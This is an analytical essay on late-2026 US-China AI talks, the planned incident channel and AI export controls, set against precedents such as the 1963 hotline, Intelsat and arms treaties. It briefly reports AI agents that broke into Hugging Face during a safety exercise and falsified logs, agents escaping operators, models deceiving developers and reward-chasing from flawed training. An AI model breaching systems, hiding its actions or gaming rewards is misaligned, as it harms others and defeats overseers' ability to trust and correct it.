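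Bessent thought the United States and China would not be discussing AI guardrails if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected the United States to write its own practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the world. American diplomats reasoned similarly about satellites in 1964, when they wanted to settle terms while their bargaining power was greatest.

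The May summit also produced a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets that phrase as excluding advanced chips, AI and export controls from the board's work.

In September, at talks in New York before Xi's state visit, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The American trade representative said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. China's commerce ministry says that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue and have already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

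Bessent and He also run the trade negotiations, and the dialogue is part of the same process. This gives the dialogue senior attention and regular meetings but also exposes it to trade disputes. The 1930s deal between Britain and Italy on hostile broadcasts had a similar weakness. The current trade truce expires in January 2027.

The two governments published separate texts on 25 and 26 September instead of signing a joint one. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American text, which sets up a channel for incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), makes the same three points in nearly the same words.

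The visible difference between the American and Chinese accounts is the name for the technology. The White House says that both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese text calls it artificial intelligence throughout. Asked about this, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American term, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. A channel for "SI incidents" could in theory exclude accidents with ordinary AI systems, but the Trump administration uses SI for all AI, so the wording probably changes little.

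The governments differ more over what the talks might lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Chinese state media want the discussion to include more countries.

### Two agendas for November

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also expected them to try to prevent misunderstandings between their systems, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

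On 2 October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account belonging to China's state broadcaster, listed Chinese aims for the November AI dialogue with the United States. Its article, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, drew on people involved in the Chinese negotiations. They wanted a common scale of AI risks, which would settle what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They also wanted rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it does not.

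Restraint agreements need penalties, and only the Chinese list mentions consequences for failing to report. It does not specify them, and it appeared in a state-media article, which does not commit Beijing to anything. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be easier to start, since each side can learn from the other before they agree on any definitions.

Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by 5 December, so it is unclear whether they met or settled any of these questions.

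### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He called this one of the trip's main achievements.

The agreement Bessent described is not in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his version and Xinhua's, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's words were a proposal and could refer to any AI system, whereas Bessent described something both men had accepted. In 2024 both governments had published the same commitment on nuclear weapons.

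If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding covers far more than the old one, but its main terms are vague. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. An officer who must confirm 120 software-proposed targets an hour has 30 seconds for each, and may come to approve them by habit.

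Armed forces also have a strong reason to keep the human role small. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a person considered a strike carefully, glanced at it or never saw it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

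### What each side refuses

Trump publicly objected to joint limits on AI during Xi's visit. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*). Two days later he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to open up the technology (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 29 September he said that governing AI jointly with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals (Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*).

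Xi's language is more cooperative. He said in Washington that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and that their competition should stay "within bounds". But when American technology leaders called for pacing AI development for safety, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering". A country that believes it is behind has good reason to suspect a proposal to slow down, because a pause would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Both governments have therefore refused, for opposite reasons, to promise to slow down, which is the commitment that would most constrain the race.

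### Chips, computing power and models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Under its rules, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the 2023 rules required a licence. In December 2025 Trump nevertheless decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

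In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Restrictions can encourage countries to develop their own technology, as American limits on satellite launches helped push Europe towards building its own rocket.

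A Chinese company can use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing power in a data centre in a third country and sending its data over the internet. A ban on shipments does not prevent this. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Customs officers do not see these rentals, so enforcement depends on data-centre operators finding out who their customers really are.

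Models can also become a chokepoint if their owner keeps them on its own computers and sells access. In June 2026, for example, foreign users of Anthropic's models lost access. Such a model is easier to withhold than the encryption programs of the 1990s, because users receive only its answers, not a copy. But users can still train a new model on those answers, which is called "distilling" the original. American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of systematically distilling American models. Beijing calls the accusation groundless.

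China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. These exceptions let Chinese companies keep seeking foreign users while the state gains some control over the underlying know-how. ChinaTalk reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

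The restrictions kept growing after the Shenzhen meeting. On 30 November China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their components, and hours later Washington published a warning about the risks of doing business in China (The Business Times, *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*). The next day China's commerce ministry objected to the limits on remote computing power and to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*).

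### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence on AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military uses, and neither can bind a government. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. China supports the UN process and in 2025 also proposed a separate world organisation for AI cooperation. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The UN therefore gives almost every state a forum to discuss AI, but the United States, which has the leading AI companies, has said that it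 will not accept rules from it.

### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have likened the planned AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was originally a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters to President Kennedy took nearly half a day to arrive through the American embassy in Moscow. The American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it began working that August.

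The hotline memorandum and its annex were mostly about equipment. They specified a telegraph circuit from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Each government had to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The annex set out who would supply the teleprinters and spare parts and how the two countries would split the circuit's rent. Messages would be encrypted, and each country would deliver the key tapes for its own messages through its embassy in the other's capital. Neither had to reveal a cipher it used elsewhere.

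The memorandum did not define an emergency. The first serious use of the line came in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson. They exchanged about twenty messages in six days. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Johnson used the line to explain that the American aircraft flying towards it were going to investigate. Such a link is best suited to messages like this one, because Moscow could see the aircraft anyway and both governments gained if it did not misread their purpose.

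In a separate agreement in September 1971, eight years after the hotline was set up, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate one of its own nuclear weapons and create a risk of nuclear war. They were to use the hotline for urgent cases. On the same day they agreed to add satellite circuits, one through Intelsat, because ordinary accidents had repeatedly cut the cable.

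| | Hotline and 1971 agreement | AI channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Emergencies; from 1971, also nuclear accidents | "Incidents", undefined |
| Who receives a message | The head of government | Not published |
| Equipment and security | Specified in an annex | Not published |
| When a government must report | Immediately, for listed nuclear incidents | Not published |
| Penalty for silence | None | None |

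An AI channel needs definitions more than the hotline did, because AI accidents are more varied and often less visible than nuclear ones. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. The same report describes a similar incident that has already happened, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would set the threshold higher, at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

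Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, since a government cannot pass on a warning it never received. The channel would also need technical staff, and he thought its survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. An American engineer describing how an agent escaped might reveal what the agent can do, and AI has no equivalent of the hotline's key tapes to solve this.

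Calls on a working line can also go unanswered. The Chinese and American presidents have had a direct telephone link since 1998, and their defence ministries have had one since 2008. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News reports that in September 2026 the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which would be separate from the AI channel.

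### Coordination or restraint?

Applying the test used for older treaties, what a government would gain by quietly ignoring a rule, gives mixed results for the AI measures.

| Measure | Gain from quietly ignoring it | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | A faster decision, with more risk of war by mistake | Restraint, but cheap to keep |
| Comparing risks and testing methods | Learning more than one reveals | Mostly coordination |
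| Agreeing on a scale of risks | Little, once both sides use it | Coordination, with a dispute over whose scale |
| Keeping the incident channel staffed | Little; a dead line serves neither side | Coordination |
| Reporting one's own incidents | Secrecy and less embarrassment | Restraint |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Speed in battle | Restraint |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Customers and influence from releasing models freely | Restraint, in part |
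| Chip, computing and model export controls | None, since neither side promised the other anything | Neither; each denies technology to a rival |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nothing, since they require nothing | Coordination |

Export controls raise a restraint problem among the sellers, as CoCom's did, but not between Washington and Beijing.

The row on reporting deserves the most attention. Suppose that reporting an incident would do a government 2 units of harm through lost secrets and embarrassment. If the government stays silent, the other country might mistake the damage it suffers for an attack, leading to a conflict that does the first government 50 units of harm. If the chance of that mistake is one in ten, the expected harm from silence is 5, so reporting is worthwhile. If the other country will probably never notice the incident, the chance may fall to one in a hundred and the expected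 harm to 0.5, so the government will keep quiet.

The channel will therefore tend to carry news of accidents that the other side can already see, as the hotline did in 1967. Governments are less likely to use it to report that a model deceived its developers inside a company's laboratory, although that might be the more useful warning. Yuyuan Tantian argued for a reporting system on the grounds that nobody could learn how the risks develop without recorded cases. Such incidents inside laboratories would teach the most, but voluntary notification will miss them unless governments have another reason to share them.

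## Does the record apply to AI, and where does the comparison fail

People who look to earlier technologies for lessons about AI disagree about which precedent to follow. Some would copy Intelsat, some prefer the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and others would rely on company law instead of a treaty. Each precedent rests on assumptions about what a government could gain by acting alone, and several of those assumptions do not hold for AI.

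### An Intelsat for AI

In March 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, proposed Intelsat as a model for any international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They admired how quickly the satellite agreement was reached. The founders signed within two years of Congress passing its satellite law because there were few of them, votes were allocated by investment, and they left the hardest arguments for a later treaty. MacAskill and Hadshar argued that Intelsat belonged beside the usual models, the wartime Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, but they did not claim that a joint AGI project would be a good idea.

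MacAskill sets out a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are important to the supply of chips. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire companies to build the models. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch. The project would encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and divide them so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access and a share of the equity. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

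The United States would have 52 percent of the equity, enough to win ordinary votes alone, as it could in Intelsat's early years. The other eight founders would share 15 percent, and countries that complied would share 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

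The two-thirds vote requirement might not protect the United States' partners. Companies could buy equity but could not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only countries' votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to meet the requirement alone. Its partners' protection would then depend on the founders' rule, under which the United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and is sure that many of its details are wrong.

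MacAskill and Hadshar concede four differences between satellites and AGI. The gains from AGI could be far larger, and so could its military importance. Governments developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. The United States could build satellites without foreign technology, but it needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make advanced AI chips. MacAskill and Hadshar think that larger gains and greater dependence on allies could make a deal easier to reach, and they would handle the military problem by keeping membership small.

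The comparison between satellites and AI is weakest on military use. The United States shared its communication satellites but refused to share rockets, which also carry warheads, and its armed forces built their own communication system. An AI model that writes business reports may also be able to plan an army's logistics or find flaws in an enemy's software, so a partner that receives the model for commercial use also receives any military capability it has.

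Another problem is how quickly rivals can catch up. Intelsat's members could not easily leave because a rival system needed a rocket, which Europe took about fifteen years to acquire. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only six or seven months behind the United States. Intelsat's founders took two years to agree, nearly four times as long as that lead. MacAskill would widen the lead by funding training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He would also encourage China to join, which is partly why he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group. But China would have to give up training frontier models in return for access that an American majority could restrict, which is roughly what France resented about satellites.

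Open global investment is an alternative that needs no new international body. Companies would build AGI, and foreign citizens, funds and governments, including rival ones, could buy voting shares in them. The host government would promise not to seize the companies. Supporters argue that property law is better tested than any new system negotiators could devise for AGI, and that a purely American state project would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. A rudimentary version already exists, since Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026.

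Open global investment could start at once, an advantage if AGI is near. But ownership has offered little protection in past crises. The victors of the First World War took Germany's overseas cables, and Britain censored foreigners' telegrams on British companies' lines. A Chinese shareholder in an American laboratory might collect dividends while export rules kept the best models out of China. Supporters accept that rivals would keep their own projects, and hope only to make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent.

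### Matching precedents to kinds of AI

Different precedents may suit different kinds of AI. Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and matched them to different kinds of AI systems.

| Kind of AI | Suggested model |
|---|---|
| Serious risk of broad harm, expensive to build and use, with physical assets that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology |
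| Minimal risk | The internet |
| Great risk, but easy to obtain | Genetic engineering, with caution about copying encryption |

The caution about encryption is consistent with the record of American export rules in the 1990s, which failed to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. Similar rules would probably also fail to contain an AI model already in circulation.

AI is hard to place in the table because one capability can move from the top row to the bottom. A model that takes a vast data centre to train belongs with nuclear technology as long as its owner keeps the weights secure. If someone steals or publishes the weights, other people can copy and run the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. A rival may also train a similar model half a year later. Rules like those for nuclear technology could therefore cover the training of a frontier model for a few months, but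 officials would then need rules for something that many people have.

Another argument, drawn from Intelsat, nuclear security and encryption standards, is that rivals can cooperate more easily without giving too much away when one side has a large lead, when the work is on widely used systems rather than frontier ones, and when their scientists already know each other. The third condition has good support. From 1994 to 1999, American weapons laboratories and Chinese nuclear institutes worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and built a demonstration storage site in Beijing. Committees from both governments approved the topics in advance. The exchange was tiny, costing about as much as two full-time staff, and it ended after a congressional report accused China of using such contacts to steal weapons secrets. Many of the report's main claims have since been discredited.

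AES supports the point about widely used systems, because this commercial standard gave everyone a useful cipher while governments kept their own ciphers secret. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, similarly favour research on verification and shared protocols.

The claim about a large lead is weaker. Intelsat's lead helped Washington set terms for allies, but the Soviet Union stayed out. Restraint between rivals seems to depend on rough parity instead. The superpowers agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when Soviet numbers had roughly caught up. China's dismissal of American calls to slow AI down fits that pattern.

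### The nuclear and chemical comparison

Many who want strict limits on AI ignore communication technologies as precedents. *The Coalition*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for an international halt to progress toward superintelligence, probably led by the United States and China. It cites nuclear non-proliferation, strategic arms reduction and technology bans as useful precedents. Wasil and colleagues also drew their lessons mainly from agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

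These treaties fit the hardest AI problem because they require rivals to give up something valuable, and some include checks on compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, resembles the AI case in one respect, because its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes in all. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and in the convention's first 25 years no member used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another.

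The comparison fails over what inspectors can check. A chemical inspector can test a sample for a listed compound. Nuclear inspectors treat about 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, a figure that depends on physics and has hardly changed in decades. No test of model weights gives such a stable answer, because what a model can do depends on further training and on the tools its users connect to it.

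Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, but the amount that matters keeps changing. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. Three years after negotiators set a cap of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, developers could stay within it and train a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computation. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ as its threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less computation than that to train, and many took far less.

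### Gains from going it alone

The telegraph treaties had an advantage that AI agreements lack, because a network is worth more to each member when others join. If one of twenty connected states leaves, it loses its links to the other nineteen, and each of them loses one. A data centre in Virginia works just as well whether or not China has signed an AI agreement. A government that leaves such an agreement keeps its models, and may gain if others continue to hold back.

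The best argument for applying the record to AI is that no country can build frontier AI alone. Advanced chips depend on a few firms in several countries, and Forethought points out that this gives American allies more bargaining power than they had over satellites. Companies also want foreign customers. But depending on a supplier is different from depending on a network. Telegraph offices in Paris and St Petersburg needed each other to exchange messages, whereas the owner of a scarce machine can sell to one side and refuse the other. This scarcity helps allies enforce rules on outsiders, as CoCom did, but it also gives outsiders a reason to build their own machines.

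Parts of AI do resemble a network. Software agents increasingly interact with websites and other agents across borders, and they need common ways to identify themselves and exchange requests. If a company's agents ignored those conventions, nobody else's systems would work with them.

### Hidden training

Engineers in Brussels could detect a badly tuned radio station by measuring its signal from their own building. Training an AI model sends no such signal abroad, so a government that broke a promise about training might conceal this until the finished model appeared, or for longer if it kept the model for its own use.

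Chips and electricity do leave traces. A large training run might average 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H200 chip. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take nearly three million chip-days, or 100,000 chips for a month or 10,000 for about ten months. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the larger site needs 140 megawatts and the smaller one 14. Satellites and electricity records would probably reveal a new 140-megawatt site. But 14 megawatts is an ordinary size for a data centre, and nothing visible from outside shows whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions.

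A state that hid its training run at the smaller site would therefore finish about nine months after a rival that trained openly at the larger one. That delay is longer than China's estimated lag behind the United States. It somewhat strengthens the case for limiting very large training runs, but it disappears if a dangerous model needs much less than 10²⁶ operations. Chip counts are also less useful for detecting later improvements to an existing model, some of which use little computation.

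Private restraint is even harder to check. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The objection is fair, although Anthropic had mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Securities law therefore provides weak verification, which no rival government could offer for its own programme.

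### One model for civilian and military work

The radio treaties could largely exempt navies because other people ran most civilian stations, which left plenty to regulate. An equivalent exemption for AI could leave almost nothing to regulate. If a government may train any model for defence, and the same model can then serve civilian customers, a company needs only a defence contract to escape a limit on training. Missile limits between Russia and the United States had less of this problem because the two countries' missiles were separate objects from their airliners.

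Rules on use, which Vaynman and Volpe prefer, can coexist with any number of general models, but checking compliance would mean watching soldiers at work. Two responses to this problem have some merit. The first is to limit training, before a model has any use, so that nobody has to distinguish military from civilian users. That would work only if armed forces accepted the limit as well, which the great naval powers refused to do with radio in 1906. The second, suggested by Forethought, is that AI might one day monitor whether a shared model serves military purposes. Governments would have to let that monitor see their own military work.

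### Treaties that move too slowly

AI negotiators could put lists of tests and thresholds in separate regulations, as the telegraph union did with its procedures in 1875. This method works when the regulations are revised before they become outdated.

OpenAI's published figures suggest that AI models could pass an agreed limit before delegates had a chance to revise it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the first stage of training improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then hugely between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Radio conferences meet every three or four years. Delegates who set a limit early in the flat period would have thought it generous, and the models could have passed it before the next conference. A standing committee with power to adjust thresholds would be faster, but governments would be giving it authority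 over their most valuable industry. Even the ITU's radio board, where far less is at stake, has struggled to question a military satellite.

### Private builders

History suggests that treaties between states can bind the private firms that build the leading AI models, though some people doubt it. Domestic licensing and the British state's purchase of coast stations eventually brought the Marconi Company under the radio rules. Under the chemical weapons treaty, inspectors can enter company premises if each government passes the necessary laws.

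The United States has not gone that far with AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. It relies on the industry to regulate itself. A company that ignores it risks embarrassment, the same weak penalty Europe's broadcasters relied on in the 1920s.

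### Systems that act by themselves

Telegraphs sent only messages that someone had decided to send, but an AI agent can break into a foreign computer against its developer's wishes. A country could therefore violate a treaty without any official choosing to. Existing agreements rely on a government being able to order its stations or ships to obey, which it cannot do with an AI system that has escaped its operators.

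This difference can make agreement easier, because an accident may hurt the country that causes it. In the earlier racing game, racing against a partner who holds back brings 4, and holding back together brings 3. Suppose each state that races adds an expected loss of A, from accidents, to both sides. Racing alone then brings 4 − A. If the other side is already racing, racing brings 1 − 2A and holding back brings −A. Either way, racing is worth 1 − A more than restraint. When A is greater than 1, a state does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so it needs no inspectors or penalties to keep it from racing. For example, a 2 percent chance of an accident that would cause a loss of 50 makes A equal to 1.

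So the kind of problem governments face depends on how dangerous advanced AI is, which is disputed. People who expect a high chance of catastrophe think racing makes no sense for anyone, while those who consider the danger small see the old restraint problem, which requires verification. Leaders may also believe that their own laboratories are careful and only the rival's are reckless, so each puts its own A near zero and races. Both governments' public statements fit the second and third views better than the first.

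### Are chips easier to control than printing presses?

Early modern rulers had to watch presses that any competent craftsman could build, but AI chips are far harder to make. Forethought calls the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch machine maker ASML irreplaceable for now, and according to ChinaTalk, each step up in AI capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last. By this standard, AI chips give governments a better chokepoint than the Frankfurt book fair or the British cable network did, and one about as good as the American monopoly on rockets.

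Governments could use limits on chip exports to control who makes frontier models. Finished models are harder to control because, much like a printed book, they can be copied, and a thief needs only a hard disk. Learning from a rival's published work requires even less. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind American laboratories, instead of six or seven, if it could not follow them closely. By that estimate, about half the possible lead is lost through product releases, papers, conversation and theft, and limits on chip exports don't stop any of these.

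### A limit on capability, and how to measure it

Any limit on AI needs a number that laboratories can compare. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal scores since GPT-3.5 and asked developers to adopt the same measure (Pachocki, 2026). He also asked them to promise not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman, the chief executive, backed the idea, and on 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits that laboratories would raise in steps as their safeguards improved.

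Laboratories train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers to problems. Perplexity measures only the first stage. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the average loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. An average loss of 0.91, about GPT-4's level, means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens, while a loss of 0.69 corresponds to two.

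Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared along the way. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99. Models below 0.8 became formidable in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at 0.76 began answering open mathematical questions in quick succession. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.7 and 0.68 and says OpenAI does not know what they will be. He did not say where the first limit should be. He also warned that AI might dramatically speed up pretraining research as soon as 2027.

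Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and praised OpenAI's openness, but found the measure unsuitable as the sole basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. IT之家 reports figures on OpenAI's models and Anthropic's internal capability scale that show what would have happened under a hypothetical limit of 0.89.

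| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit would have stopped the third-best model and let the best one through.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises Kaplan's other objections, which concern how laboratories would respond to a limit. A developer could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to worsen a model's score without weakening the model. It could also shift effort to reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk of misbehaviour because faulty training exercises can teach a model to chase the reward instead of doing the job. Anthropic uses thousands of these training exercises and has evidence that defective ones contributed to recent incidents.

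Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that laboratories use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a passage makes 1,000 tokens under one system and the model's average loss is 0.9, for a total of 900. A laboratory that cuts the same passage into 800 longer tokens, and predicts it equally well, has the same total loss but an average of 1.125, so its model wrongly looks much weaker. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but scores would still depend on the choice of test text. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code, and a competitor that left most code out of pretraining and taught it later could do badly on such a test.

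A radio station could not fool the engineers in Brussels without losing its listeners, but an AI laboratory loses nothing when its perplexity score gets worse, because customers never see it.

Kaplan would also measure a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Gaming several measures at once is harder than gaming one. According to IT之家, he also favours stationing outside auditors inside the companies, and a pause before a laboratory uses a new model to develop the next. The auditors would probably achieve more than any choice of metric, because they could see what a laboratory changed and ask why. Between rival governments, though, they would be inspectors, with access to far more information than a score provides.

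Limits on computing power for research raise similar problems. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the work that should count towards such a limit. They want a definition that still slows progress when companies relabel their projects, so they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds AI up. The American government faced the same difficulty when France and West Germany called their Symphonie satellites an experiment. Anthropic's rule requires a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable, but the rule exempts safety work, and the company decides what counts as safety work.

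American limits on AI might hold for a while without China. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories delayed their releases by six months, Chinese ones would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap would hardly change. Restrictions on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, the United States would lose less by restraining itself than the racing game implies, because China would gain less from that restraint. The estimate depends on how much Chinese laboratories learn from American models, which outsiders can't measure well, and a Chinese breakthrough in chips would weaken it.

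### Which AI questions resemble which precedents

Taken one rule at a time, an AI agreement could resemble several precedents.

| AI question | Closest precedent | Gain from quietly breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Common formats for tests and incident reports | Telegraph codes | Little, since others could not use the results |
| Identifying AI agents on foreign networks | Radio procedures for ships | Little for companies, a good deal for spies |
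| Blocking foreign AI services at home | The right to stop a telegram | None, because each government keeps its freedom |
| AI-written propaganda aimed abroad | The 1936 broadcasting convention | Influence, at no cost at home |
| Limits on training frontier models | Arms limitation | A lead over a rival that complies |

The first three rows resemble the successes. Businesses would have reason to identify their agents, because foreign websites could turn away unidentified ones, as coast stations could turn away ships that repeatedly broke the radio rules. Intelligence agencies would want an exemption and would probably take one even if the text didn't grant it. A clause on foreign AI services could be modeled on the censorship articles of the 1865 telegraph treaty. It would disappoint anyone who hoped that AI would spread free speech, but China and the United States could both sign it.

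Propaganda looks harder to control now than in the 1930s. States then faced hardly any penalty for broadcasting it, but everyone knew which country a radio transmitter was in. Messages written by AI and posted under invented names can conceal their origin, so the state responsible is less likely to be discovered. A state can also produce them in any language for almost nothing.

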